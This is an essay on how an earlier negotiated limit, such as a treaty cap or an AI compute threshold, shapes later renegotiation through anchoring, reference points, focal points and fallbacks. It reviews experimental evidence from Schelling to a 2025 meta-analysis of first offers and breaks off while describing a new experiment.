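# Anchoring and Focal-Point Effects of Initial Limits in Later Negotiations

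## How an earlier limit can affect a later negotiation

Parties that agree on a number often have to negotiate over it again. Governments revisit arms ceilings and pollution targets, unions and employers reopen wage agreements, and borrowers renegotiate loans. Everyone at the later talks knows the earlier number, and it can influence what they ask for and accept even after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply. Psychologists, economists and scholars of international relations have studied this influence under several names, the best known being anchoring and focal points.

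An initial limit is the first number or rule that parties adopt on a matter they may negotiate again. Suppose two blocs of states have adopted one and renegotiate it some years later, when one bloc wants it much stricter. They may end up close to the old number simply because it is the old number. Or they may take it as a baseline and tighten it, reaching a stricter limit than they could have reached without it. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to sign a weak agreement now. A weak limit could be a step towards a strong one, but if it would make a strong one harder to get later, holding out may be wiser.

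An AI compute threshold is the amount of computation a developer can use to train a model before legal duties apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Lawmakers have already adopted the first thresholds, and if states ever agree on an international one, they will probably have to revise it as the technology changes.

### An example with numbers

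Blocs A and B have a treaty that caps each of them at 100 units of something that worries the other. A lower cap is stricter, just as a lower compute threshold is stricter because it covers more models. The treaty is about to expire, and if the talks fail there will be no cap. A wants a much stricter cap, while B would happily renew at 100 but would accept anything down to 40 rather than have no cap. A would accept anything up to 100, though at 100 it gains hardly anything over having no cap. Any cap from 40 to 100 is therefore better for both sides than no deal.

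*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why a range like this is awkward. Whatever point the parties consider, at least one of them would have retreated further to save the deal, and the other knows it. "There is no resting place," Schelling wrote. The blocs' interests rule out 30 and 110 but don't determine whether they settle on 45 or 95. Something else has to, and the old limit of 100 is an obvious candidate. It can bias the negotiators' judgement, give B a sense of what it is owed, or show each side what the other expects. It can also determine what happens if the talks fail.

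### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of later estimates, offers and demands to shift toward a number seen earlier. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated it by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in a group that saw 10 and 45 in a group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

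*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) describes psychologists' two main explanations for anchoring. The first is that people start at the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop as soon as they reach a plausible value, which is usually too soon. The second is that the anchor brings to mind facts that support it. For example, a buyer who sees a house listed at $750,000 notices the spacious garden and the oak floors.

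Either way, anchoring predicts a small move from 100, perhaps to 90 or 85. It affects A as well as B. A negotiator who would have opened at 45 with no treaty in mind may open at 70 and think that bold. Anchoring can also favour the stricter side, since an old cap of 50 would pull the talks towards a lower limit. An experiment can test for anchoring by changing only the old number and checking whether the new number moves too.

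Treaty negotiations rarely allow anchoring to be isolated as clearly as in the wheel experiment. The wheel's number was irrelevant to the question about Africa, but negotiators can learn from a cap that has been in force for some years what both sides could accept and what inspectors could check. A bloc that stays near an earlier limit of 100 for those reasons is learning from experience, though to an outside observer its behavior looks the same as bias.

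### Reference points and entitlements

A reference point is the outcome from which a party measures gains and losses. It matters because of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If both blocs measure from 100, a cap of 70 is a gain of 30 for A and a loss of 30 for B. Suppose, for illustration, that losses weigh twice as much as gains. B then resists the cut as strongly as it would pursue a gain of 60, while A pushes for a gain of only 30, so the cap barely changes.

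But A might not measure its gains and losses from 100. If it came to the talks with a goal of 50, a cap of 70 leaves it 20 short, and both blocs see a loss. *How, when and why do negotiators use reference points* (Mann, Warsitzka and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research showing that negotiators who see a loss demand more, concede less and take more risks with the deal. The talks would then probably break down.

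Mann and colleagues interviewed 58 experienced German negotiators from business, labour relations and politics. Of these, 33 said they used a previous agreement or current contract with the same partner as a reference point, while 42 used their own goals and 34 their own bottom lines. Only 15 mentioned a proposal made during the talks. Sellers in particular used the existing contract, presumably because they hoped to improve on it, the researchers thought. An earlier limit can become a baseline for tightening in the same way. In 29.6% of the cases they described, the negotiators changed their reference points along the way. These figures count what people remember using and do not measure how much any reference point affected a result. The 12 political negotiators were parliamentarians and city officials, so their position was quite different from that of the blocs in the example.

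People can come to feel entitled to terms that began as a reference point. In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) tested whether that feeling survives when the old terms can no longer be met. They told 45 pairs of students in Vienna to imagine they were two department heads in a firm that had always paid the better performer 1,660 points and the other 830. A general knowledge quiz decided which student counted as the better performer. Then, for nearly every pair, the salary budget shrank from 2,490 points to 2,050, and the two had 15 minutes to agree on how to divide it. If they failed, neither earned anything from the bargaining.

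In earlier experiments with this symmetrical set-up but no prior claims, people almost always split the money equally. Here the quiz winner took 60.5% on average, and only 11% of agreements were equal splits. The most common result was two thirds for the winner, the same ratio as in the prior claims. Even the losers thought a neutral arbitrator would give the winner 61.6%. Neither student had a better fallback, so a stronger bargaining position cannot explain the gap. However, the claims came from a quiz and a company policy, not from an earlier agreement between the two students. Some pairs may also have chosen two thirds because it was a conspicuous number.

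People often confuse anchors with reference points. One retail manager interviewed by Mann and colleagues called wage settlements in the wholesale trade "an important anchor" when he meant the standard by which others judged his results. Academics also confuse the two, according to the abstract of a research seminar, *Anchors, Target Values, and Credit Card Payments*. But anchors and reference points can have different effects. In *Contingent Behavior, Biases, and Adaptivity in Distributive Negotiation*, Del Missier and Fum (2003) had 96 students buy books from a computer program that the students thought was a human seller. The program opened at 100,000 or 110,000 lire, and the experimenters set the stated market price above or below the opening price to make it look like a bargain or a bad deal.

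The higher opening offer raised the students' first counteroffers by about 4,200 lire and final prices by about 5,700. The counteroffers are the better measure of anchoring, because the program made concessions by rule from its opening offer, which alone would raise final prices. Framing the opening offer as a gain or a loss changed how satisfied the students were with it and the targets and limits they set themselves, but had no significant effect on the final price.

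### Focal points

A focal point is an outcome that parties settle on because it stands out and each expects the other to expect it. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains Schelling's idea in terms of equilibria, which are outcomes that neither side wants to depart from alone as long as it expects the other to stay. When a situation has several equilibria, anything in the parties' shared history or surroundings that draws attention to one of them can lead both sides to expect it and therefore settle on it. This can happen without either side misjudging anything or feeling wronged. B may think a cap of 50 is unfair and still accept it, because B is sure that A will hold out for 50 and expects B to give way.

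In *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) distinguish payoff features that can stand out, such as an equal split, from labels, such as the name of a strategy. When a label changes the result, coordination is the likely reason, because nobody prefers the word "heads" to the word "tails". They also count precedent as a possible cue, but warn that a precedent may also seem fair to the people who follow it, which makes it hard for an experimenter to tell a focal point from an entitlement.

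The two natural candidates in the example are 100, because it is already the cap, and 50, because it is a round number and half of 100. Zero stands out even more, but B would not accept it. Focal-point reasoning does not predict 93. Once the blocs have left 100, neither has a particular reason to stop at 93, and each can see that the other has none, so a small adjustment is the hardest kind to settle on. Anchoring, however, makes a small adjustment likely. The old limit has some influence even if the blocs abandon it, because a treaty at 120 would have made 60 the obvious half.

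### The fallback

The fallback, which bargaining theorists call the threatpoint, is what each party gets if the new negotiation fails. So far the example has assumed that the treaty expires, so failure means no cap. A can gain some leverage by threatening to let the treaty lapse, since renewal at 100 is worth little to A and a great deal to B.

If one clause instead kept the treaty in force until the parties replaced it, the fallback would favour B, which is content with 100. B could keep that cap by refusing everything else. Caps from 40 to 99 would still be better than no cap, but for B each of them would be worse than walking away, because the cap would then stay at 100.

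A can still get a stricter cap if it has something to trade. If each unit of tightening lowers B's payoff by 1 and raises A's by 1.5, moving the cap from 100 to 70 lowers B's payoff by 30 and raises A's by 45. Any payment or concession on another subject worth between 30 and 45 then leaves both better off. If A has nothing to offer, the cap stays at 100, however well the negotiators reason and whatever they think is fair.

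Of the 58 negotiators Mann and colleagues interviewed, only 16 said they focused on their best alternative agreement with someone else, and six said they focused on what would happen without an agreement. B's fallback can still allow it to refuse a cap of 70, even if B never judges success by comparison with that fallback.

If the blocs meet and renew the limit at 100, all four explanations fit. To tell them apart, we need to compare cases with different old numbers but the same fallback, or cases with the same number, with and without an expiry clause. If the limit changes, the size of the change also helps, since a drift to 90 suggests anchoring and a jump to 50 suggests a focal point.

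### Offers, agreements and laws

Much of the evidence on early numbers is not about agreed limits. Many experiments study first offers, which nobody has yet accepted. Other studies look at limits that a government imposed, such as minimum wages and price caps.

| | First offer | Signed agreement | Limit imposed by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has accepted it | Only the party making it | Both parties | Possibly neither |
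| Who can change it | The party making it | Usually both together | The legislature or regulator |
| What happens to it if talks fail | It lapses | It may lapse or stay in force | It stays in force |

A first offer can anchor a negotiation and may suggest a focal point, but by itself it gives the other side no entitlement and doesn't change the fallback. Schelling's house buyer, who would really pay $20,000, can say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller can ignore him unless the buyer has committed himself, for instance with an enforceable bet that he will pay no more. An offer also provokes reactions that an old treaty may not. Petrowsky and colleagues note that an ambitious opening offer can make the person making it look powerful and confident, or it can insult the other side and wreck the talks. A limit that both blocs signed years ago is unlikely to insult either of them. A large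 effect of first offers in the laboratory could therefore overstate the effect of an old agreement, because part of the laboratory effect comes from what the offer signals, or understate it, because a signed agreement can also create entitlements and supply the fallback.

Laws also differ in that a statute forbidding anything looser than 100 removes looser results from the bargaining, even if it has no psychological effect. To learn whether the number also changes what people want, a researcher has to study people whom the law still allows to act as they did before, or what happens after repeal. Some imposed numbers involve no bargaining. The seminar abstract on credit cards cites research in which printing a minimum payment on the statement reduced the amount people paid towards their bill. Cardholders can pay more than the minimum without anyone's consent, whereas A cannot tighten the treaty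 unless B agrees.

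## Schelling's theory of focal points and the experiments that test it

When both sides would accept any of several outcomes, bargaining ends only when one of them makes the last concession. In his 1956 essay, Schelling asked why either would. A negotiator concedes after concluding that the other side won't, and the other side holds out because it expects the negotiator to concede. Each side's expectation depends on a guess about the other's, which depends on a further guess, so reasoning about payoffs alone never settles the matter. Schelling concentrated in the essay on one way out, which is to make a commitment so binding and visible that only the other side can still concede. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) proposed that the guessing can also stop at a focal point.

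### From silent coordination to open bargaining

Schelling began with people who want to coordinate but cannot communicate. He gave puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample, usually of about 40 people. In one, two players would win a prize if they both named heads or both named tails, and 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. In another, people had to meet a stranger in New York with no agreed place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. When people had to write the same positive number as everyone else, two fifths wrote 1, although people who are simply asked for a number often say 3, 7 or 13. A good focal point has to be unique as well as prominent, and there are many favourite numbers but only one smallest number.

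He then gave the players conflicting interests. In a new version of the coin game, matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, while matching on tails reversed the prizes. Heads was the choice of 16 of the 22 players it favoured and 15 of the 22 it disadvantaged. If all the players had chosen the side that offered them $3, none would have won anything.

In another puzzle, two army commanders each had to draw a line on a map for his troops to occupy, without consulting the other. A river ran through the map. Each commander wanted as much land as possible but also wanted to avoid a battle, which would follow if their lines overlapped or left a gap. Of 43 people, 28 drew their line exactly along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, so a commander who rejected the river as unfair had almost no chance of matching the other's line elsewhere.

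Schelling argued that focal points matter even though negotiators can usually talk, because a concession changes what the other side expects next. Someone who has been demanding 60% and drops to 50% can plausibly stop there. If they drop to 49%, the other side will expect them to keep conceding. An army can likewise retreat to a river without being expected to retreat further, because both armies can see that the river is the natural place to make a stand. Once it has given up the river, no later position looks like a place to stop. The advancing army can also push as far as the river without seeming to want everything.

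Schelling's second argument concerns negotiations with a deadline. If talks end at midnight, there must be a last moment when each side can change its offer, and neither can then see what the other is doing. However long they have been talking, they finish by guessing, like the two commanders. This gives an advantage to any proposal that is already complete. Suppose two people must agree exactly on how to divide 100 objects. If one has listed the 80 she wants and the other has only refused, her list may be the only division they have any hope of both naming as time runs out.

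### Precedents, the status quo and round numbers

An earlier agreement is one of the most common sources of a focal point. Schelling thought that precedent had an influence far beyond its logical or legal force, and that negotiators often lose the will to bargain when there is a dramatic precedent. He pointed to strike settlements that set the pattern for later ones, and to oil royalties in the Middle East, where several agreements quickly converged on a 50–50 split after the Second World War. He claimed that parties follow precedents even when the circumstances differ, though he acknowledged that some precedents deserve to be followed because the circumstances are similar.

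The status quo can also be a focal point. In one of Schelling's games, one player received a sheet of paper marked with an X and the other a blank sheet. Each could leave the sheet alone or change it by erasing or adding an X. If exactly one sheet ended up with an X, its holder won $3 and the other player won $2. Otherwise, neither won anything. The players would have won the same prizes if both had changed their sheets, with the $3 going to the other player. But 18 of 22 players with the X kept it, and 14 of 19 with a blank sheet left it blank, though this could win them only the smaller prize.

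Round numbers attract agreement for the same reason. A car salesman whose "rock-bottom" price comes to $2,507.63 can expect to be bargained down to $2,500. When countries shared the cost of the United Nations' relief agency in the 1940s, they considered many formulas and settled on 1% of gross national product. Schelling noted that the United States also wanted this figure, so the example doesn't show how much of the agreement was due to the round number and how much to American power.

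A negotiator can commit to an awkward number if it follows from a simple rule. Schelling observed in the 1956 essay that it is hard to commit to $2.07½ when $2.02¼ would do just as well. But a negotiator can commit to profit sharing or cost-of-living increases, and the calculation may then produce $2.07½. A focal principle is a conspicuous rule of this kind, from which the numbers in an agreement follow. Parity between two sides is another example.

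### Why "none" holds better than "some"

In the Second World War the two sides refrained from using poison gas against each other, largely without any explicit agreement. Schelling doubted that they could have tacitly agreed to use a little, because each side might have had a different idea of how much was allowed, where, and against whom. Using no gas avoids these questions. Both sides can recognise the difference between none and some without discussion because it is a difference in kind, while the difference between some and slightly more is only one of degree.

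He applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons, which the United States had not used in Korea. By the late 1950s engineers could make them in almost any size, and the smallest could pass for a form of artillery. Schelling still saw a reason to treat them as special, though many people no longer did. Because the sizes formed a continuous range, no particular size was a natural place to draw a line, and the only limit that both sides could expect each other to observe was no use at all. Both sides also had reason to fear breaking this limit, since they might not find another in time, and a single use would weaken it in every later war.

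Explicit agreements can sustain intermediate limits that tacit expectations cannot. Schelling described neighbourhoods in which white residents left as black residents arrived. Nobody could expect the process to stop at 10, 30 or 60%, so tacit expectations were stable only at the extremes. He saw housing quotas as an attempt to hold a middle position by replacing tacit expectations with communication and enforcement. A written treaty with inspectors can likewise hold two countries to a cap of 93. Schelling's theory is more useful for predicting which number the countries will choose than whether they will keep to it.

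### What the theory implies for a second round

Schelling was writing about where troops stop, but his argument can be extended to the renewal of a treaty. Suppose the two blocs are renewing their cap of 100, and A proposes 93. Since 93 is not a natural stopping place, B has to consider what A will ask for next. If B concedes seven units, it could end up conceding twenty, so it has a reason to refuse even a cut that would do it little harm. If B instead proposed raising the cap to 105, A would have the same worry. Both blocs, including the one that dislikes the old limit, therefore have reason to defend it against small changes.

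If A proposes lowering a cap of 100 to 50, B must give up far more than if A proposes 80. But 50 is half the old cap, so B can more easily believe that A will stop there, and the two sides may find it easier to agree on than 80. Over several rounds, the limit should stay the same for long periods and then jump to another conspicuous point, with few small adjustments. Checking whether real treaties followed this pattern requires examining their records.

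The deadline also favours the old limit. A treaty contains definitions, counting rules and inspection procedures as well as a number, and the existing text is the only complete version both blocs already know. If they are still arguing over a new text in the last hours before the treaty expires, the old one is the easiest to agree on in time.

Whether a jump makes the limit stricter or looser depends on which other point stands out, and the parties can try to influence that. Schelling thought much of the skill in bargaining goes into preparation, such as deciding which statistics the negotiators will have in front of them and which precedents they will think of. A would do better to use the years before the talks to make one particular stricter cap seem the obvious next step than to haggle over 93 or 95 during them.

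If the blocs first agreed on a rule, however, such as a cap equal to a fixed share of some total, the number can move a little every year while the rule remains the focal point. A first limit of zero should also be harder to loosen than a first limit of 100, because loosening it would cross the line between none and some, which a limit of 100 has already crossed.

### Conflicting interests weaken focal points

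Schelling's results came from small, informal samples. According to the review by Isoni and colleagues, later researchers confirmed that people coordinate well when their interests are the same. Results are much more mixed when the focal point favors one party.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked pairs of players to choose between options labelled X and Y without communicating, and paid them only if they made the same choice. When both options paid each player $5, 76% chose X, enough for two randomly paired players to match 64% of the time. In another version, a match on X paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and a match on Y reversed these amounts. Only 52% chose X, and the matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins. The matching rate was 46% when the larger payment was $6 and 47% when it was $10.

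Because the choice between X and Y hardly resembles a negotiation, Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui (2013) designed a game that is closer to one. Two players saw a grid with a base for each of them and two discs worth money. Each privately claimed one or both discs. If their claims did not overlap, they kept what they had claimed; otherwise, neither got anything. In some games, each disc lay nearer to one player's base, which suggested an obvious division although distance had no role in the rules. In others, the discs' positions suggested no particular division. The table gives the players' expected earnings as a share of the money available.

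| Value of the two discs | Each disc nearer one player | No such clue |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict of interest | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

With discs worth 6 and 5, about three quarters of players claimed the nearer one, even when it was worth less. So a focal point can survive some conflict of interest when the players see the game as a division of property. But the benefit of the clue shrank as the stakes became more unequal, and at 10 and 1 it was no longer statistically significant. Two blocs that disagree about whether a cap should be 45 or 95 are probably closer to the unequal end of the table than the equal end.

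Later experiments tested whether unequal payoffs make coordination harder because players dislike unequal results or because they each want a different result. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) used a game in which the same player earned more wherever the two coordinated, so neither had anything to gain by holding out for a different point. Players agreed more often than when their preferences conflicted, even with payoffs of 17 and 4, so the conflict reduced agreement more than the inequality did. Players also relied on the clue less when they didn't know how much each disc was worth to the other, which matters because governments rarely know exactly what a limit is worth to each other. But Sitzia and Zheng (2019) found that teams of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were close, and governments also decide in groups.

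In all these games the players were silent. When Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui (2014) gave players 90 seconds to make and revise claims that both could see, the players first made sure that all the money was claimed and then tried to keep the shares as equal as possible. The position of the discs mattered only when several divisions met both conditions, and it then influenced who got the larger share. This counts against the stronger version of Schelling's claim about open bargaining. It suggests that two blocs would replace an old limit of 100 with a new cap that both considered more efficient or more equal, and that the old limit would mainly help them choose among caps that were about equally good. However, the position of a disc is a much weaker clue than a treaty that both sides have signed and lived with.

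### Whether an established focal point lasts

*Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) tested focal points that came from players' experience rather than from a clue on a screen. The researchers first got people used to a particular division, then watched whether they kept to it. They recruited 252 students at the University of Michigan, in groups of 12. In each game, two players demanded lottery tickets, which gave them a chance of winning $10. If the two demands were compatible, both players got what they had asked for. If not, they usually got nothing, though demands just over the limit had some chance of succeeding. One player could win up to 10 tickets and the other up to 5, so there was no single obvious way to divide them.

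Each student played ten practice games against a computer, whose demands gradually moved towards one of four divisions that theorists have proposed as natural solutions:

- equal shares, with 4.1 tickets each;
- shares in proportion to the most each player could hope for, 6.8 and 3.4;
- the Nash bargaining solution, which makes the product of the two players' gains as large as possible, 8.4 and 2.9;
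- the utilitarian solution, which makes the sum as large as possible, 9.9 and 2.1.

The students then played 40 real games against one another, changing partners and roles. Throughout, a display showed what everyone else in the group had recently demanded.

Each group began near the division it had practised, but two of the four divisions did not last. In the main experiment, students trained on equal shares opened with typical demands of about 4.8 and 3.8 tickets and finished at about 6.7 and 3.5. Groups trained on the utilitarian solution also moved away from it. Groups trained on the Nash solution stayed almost exactly there, while those trained on proportional shares moved somewhat but stayed in the same region. These last two divisions lay in the range where neither player could gain by changing only their own demand. Outside that range, a player could typically gain about half a ticket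 per game, worth around five cents, and that was enough to shift the group's demands.

These groups moved gradually through inconspicuous numbers and settled on others like them, rather than jumping from one focal point to the next. Binmore and colleagues had chosen a game with many closely spaced options partly because, they pointed out, a population can drift along a continuous scale but not from driving on the left to driving on the right. A treaty cap is also a number on a continuous scale. But each student could raise a demand slightly without anyone's consent and try again a minute later, whereas a bloc that wants to change a cap needs the other bloc to agree and may have to wait years for the next opportunity.

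The researchers worried that their display had encouraged this behaviour, because it showed students which demand would pay best if the others played as before. They removed that feature in another set of games that started from equal shares, and the groups drifted in much the same way.

Afterwards the students said what they thought would be a fair division. The typical answer in each group was close to what the group had ended up demanding, regardless of the division it started from, though individual answers varied much more. Gächter and Riedl's quiz winners kept their sense of entitlement after there was no longer enough money to satisfy it, but these students' sense of what was fair seems to have changed along with their demands. If the same happens with treaties, a bloc may stop feeling entitled to the old limit once that limit is no longer in force.

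### Prices after a cartel ends

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high. After the authorities break one up, the firms still remember the agreed price. Chowdhury and Crede (2020), in *Post-Cartel Tacit Collusion*, tested what happens next with 228 students, who played in groups of three as competing sellers. Each seller had a cost of 90 and chose a price from 90 to 102, and whoever charged least made the sale. In most versions of the game, the three could make a non-binding agreement to charge 102 during the first ten rounds. If all three charged 102, each would earn 4 points, but a seller who undercut the others at 101 would earn 11. After round ten, the experimenters removed the option to agree, and the game continued for at least ten more rounds.

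In the simplest version with agreements, groups kept the same members and faced no fines. Their lowest price averaged 5.96 points above cost while agreements were possible and 5.73 afterwards, compared with 2.13 in the same later rounds for groups that never had the chance to agree. In a version that began with ten extra rounds without agreements, the margin fell further once agreements ended, from 6.53 to 4.67, but stayed well above 2.13. The effect of an agreement therefore lasted at least ten rounds after agreements ended. It also appeared when sellers risked fines for fixing prices.

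In another version, the experimenters rematched the sellers with strangers when agreements ended. The average margin fell from 4.51 to 2.56, close to the level in groups that had never been able to agree. Everyone still knew the number 102, and many had charged it successfully, but they had no experience with their new partners. This fits Schelling's account better than anchoring, since a remembered number should influence a seller's judgement whoever the partners are, while a focal point works only if each seller expects the others to follow it.

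Chowdhury and Crede found two reasons why high prices persisted. If all three sellers had charged 102 in one round, prices tended to stay high in the next, and this effect lasted to the end of the game. Groups with more past rounds of successful price-fixing also charged more at first, presumably because their members had learned to trust one another, but this effect disappeared after about five rounds. Even before rematching, sellers who knew it would happen at some point cheated on 69.6% of occasions, compared with 36.2% in the simplest version, though the difference was only weakly significant.

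Only about half the groups that stayed together without fines ever made a cartel work, so the averages depend on a few groups. The price of 102 was the highest the rules allowed and the best for the three sellers jointly. They had to trust one another to keep to it, but they did not disagree about which price to aim for. The blocs do disagree about their target, so for them the experiment is better evidence that shared expectations can last after an agreement ends than that they can settle a dispute. It also suggests that an old limit will lose some of its influence if a new government or member state joins the talks with no experience of keeping to it. A limit set by law, such as a price ceiling, can also give sellers a common target without any agreement.

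### The objection that focal points are identified only in hindsight

Almost any number can be made to look special after the fact. If the blocs renew the cap at 100, the result can be explained as the status quo, and 50 can be explained as half the old cap. Similarly, 75 is halfway between those two, and 80 is a round number and a cut of one fifth. A theory that can explain every result this way makes no predictions, so it would be useless to someone deciding today whether to sign a weak first limit.

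Schelling's own puzzles show that focal points can be hard to predict. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax bill without talking, and most split it $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people divided the bill equally instead. Both answers look obvious in hindsight. In another puzzle, he presented two candidates with the same number of votes and expected that people would be unable to coordinate on either, but 16 of 18 people chose the candidate listed first.

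Schelling did not think that anyone could find focal points by logic alone, and wrote that this part of game theory was "inherently dependent on empirical evidence". Experimenters have therefore measured what stands out before testing whether it affects bargaining. Crawford and colleagues knew that X was the more conspicuous label because 76% of people chose it when nothing else was at stake. Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui could check that players used the position of the discs when their interests coincided. Because both groups identified the focal point independently of the result they wanted to explain, the prediction could fail, as it did in Crawford's games.

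The theory implies that agreements should cluster on a few points and rarely fall between them. A large collection of renegotiated limits spread evenly between the old number and zero would contradict it, even if someone could explain afterward why each limit was special.

Experiments that measure one clue at a time do not show which clue people will follow when several compete, and Isoni and colleagues found little research on that question. In an experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1992), two players had to divide £10 that they could earn only by pooling four aces. When one player held three aces and the other held one, the two obvious splits were equal shares and shares in proportion to the aces. About half of the players in each position asked for £5. Among those with three aces, only 12% asked for £7.50, while 24% asked for £6, a round number between the two. Competing focal points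 can therefore produce a compromise between them, so a moderate change in a treaty limit would not by itself refute the theory.

Schelling suggested a method for future talks that avoids hindsight. He imagined asking people to write down a limit on nuclear weapons without consulting each other, with a prize if they all wrote the same one. He predicted that many people would choose simple limits such as "none" and that few or no others would match anyone who proposed a more elaborate one. Researchers could ask officials the same question before a negotiation begins. For past treaties, documents from before the talks may record which numbers the parties were already discussing, and a historian can list the candidates from these documents before looking at the result.

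## Experiments on first offers

Anchoring is easier to test than focal points, because researchers don't first have to learn what stands out to people. For nearly 60 years they have varied an early number in a negotiation, usually the first offer, and compared the results.

### Why people anchor

Psychologists call it insufficient adjustment when people stop too close to an anchor. A buyer who sees a used car priced at $12,000 may work down to $10,500 and stop because that seems plausible. If she had started from a friend's guess of $7,000 and worked upwards, she might have stopped at $9,000, which would also have seemed plausible.

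The other main explanation is selective accessibility, the idea that an anchor brings supporting facts to mind. According to HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, a high price can make a buyer notice a house's garden, and a low number led mechanics to think about a car's worn belts and ailing clutch.

Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, review evidence that favours selective accessibility. Anchoring occurs even in tasks that require no adjustment. Paying people to be accurate has mostly made no difference, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, so laziness is a poor explanation. In one experiment, Strack and Mussweiler asked people whether Berlin's Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, then asked some for its height and others for its width. The number affected estimates of height much more than estimates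 of width, although both groups had seen it. If the same is true of treaties, an old cap on missiles should influence a new cap on missiles more than a new cap on warheads.

### The sale of a pharmaceutical plant

*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments on the effect of making the first offer in a negotiation. Its best-known exercise, which other researchers have reused many times, is the sale of a pharmaceutical plant. Two people negotiate the price, one for the company selling the plant and one for the company buying it. Each has private instructions, including a limit they should not go beyond. The buyer makes the first offer in some negotiations and the seller in others.

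In all three experiments, whoever made the first offer got the better price, and that offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the person receiving the offer thought about the other side's alternatives, the other side's limit or their own target. This fits selective accessibility, because each of these thoughts gives the recipient a reason to doubt the opening number. Orr and Guthrie list correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 between first offer and final price for the groups that knew the other side's alternatives or limit, but each group had fewer than 20 cases, too few to show whether some influence remained. Researchers later repeated the plant sale in Thailand with the same result, according to Columbia Business School.

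### The 2025 meta-analysis

Petrowsky and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 374 effects from 90 studies of first offers, with 16,334 participants. Because the studies measured success in different units, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of results within the groups, with a correction for small samples. For example, if prices for similar cars typically vary by about $1,000 around their average, and sellers who make the first offer get $420 more on average than those who don't, g is 0.42.

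In the table, a positive g means a better result for the person who made the offer, or who made the more ambitious one. The fourth column shows the range in which 80% of the true effects in different settings should fall. The last column gives corrected estimates from the methods that detected publication bias.

| Comparison | Effects | Average g | 80% range | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
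| Moving first or second: value of the agreement | 80 | 0.42 | −0.32 to 1.16 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Size of first offer and value of the agreement | 53 | 1.56 (r = 0.62) | 0.29 to 2.83 | 0.82 to 1.44 |
| Ambitious or moderate first offer: value of the agreement | 187 | 1.14 | −0.12 to 2.40 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Ambitious first offer: chance of a deal | 13 | −0.42 | −0.83 to −0.01 | No bias found |
| Ambitious first offer: recipient's satisfaction | 41 | −0.40 | −0.64 to −0.17 | −0.34 |

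Petrowsky and colleagues interpret the first figure to mean that 60 in 100 negotiators benefit from moving first, and the third to mean that 75 in 100 benefit from making an ambitious offer rather than a moderate one. But ambitious offers also led to more impasses (talks that end without a deal) and left recipients less satisfied.

The correlation of 0.62 does not by itself show that first offers change final prices. A seller with another buyer waiting may open high and also settle high, even if the first buyer ignores the opening offer. The figure of 1.14 is better evidence of cause because it comes from experiments in which researchers chose the offers, but its size depends on how far apart those offers were. For each additional 1% between two opening offers, g rose by about 0.045, so a comparison of $1,100 with $1,000 would give a g of about 0.45.

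### How far to trust these averages

Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that find nothing, so an average of published results can be too high. Petrowsky and colleagues applied seven methods for detecting this bias. Of the three results on the value of agreements, only the correlation stayed reliably above zero after correction. Three of the four corrected estimates for moving first were close to zero. The corrected estimates for ambitious offers varied by method. One was 0.32 and statistically significant, while another was 0.56 but not significant. The two harmful effects showed little sign of bias, although the one on impasses rests on only seven studies.

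The effects were also smaller when people negotiated over more than one issue. Across all the results on the value of agreements, g was 1.17 with one issue, 0.35 with two, and 0.71 with three or more. The estimated advantage of moving first in talks on three or more issues was 0.21, and the true value could easily be zero.

When a negotiation covers several issues, people can trade a concession on one for a gain on another, and an opening offer can reveal which trades are possible. The Association for Psychological Science's *When to Make the First Move* describes a version of the plant sale in which the two sides also had to agree on a transfer date. If both want the same date and the seller reveals this in an opening offer, the buyer can pretend to dislike the date and demand a lower price for accepting it. Petrowsky and colleagues cite experiments in which moving first backfired for this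 reason, but they did not find a disadvantage on average.

Another problem is that failed talks have no final price, so average prices leave them out. If an extreme demand drives away the most reluctant buyers, the average among those who remain will make the demand look more successful than it was. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* reports this objection from Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School, who adds that people in experiments may want a deal more than real negotiators do.

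Of the 374 effects, 357 came from one-time interactions and 366 from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms. Most of the studies (77 of 90) used Western participants. Only six were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses in advance.

### Power, anger and the number itself

Few of the 90 studies had measured why first offers work, so Petrowsky and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,121 people in the United States. In one, 1,052 participants played the buyer in the plant sale and could pay at most $25 million. The seller, whose replies followed a script, opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. In the other, 1,069 participants negotiated over several issues in the sale of a café, again with four levels of opening offer.

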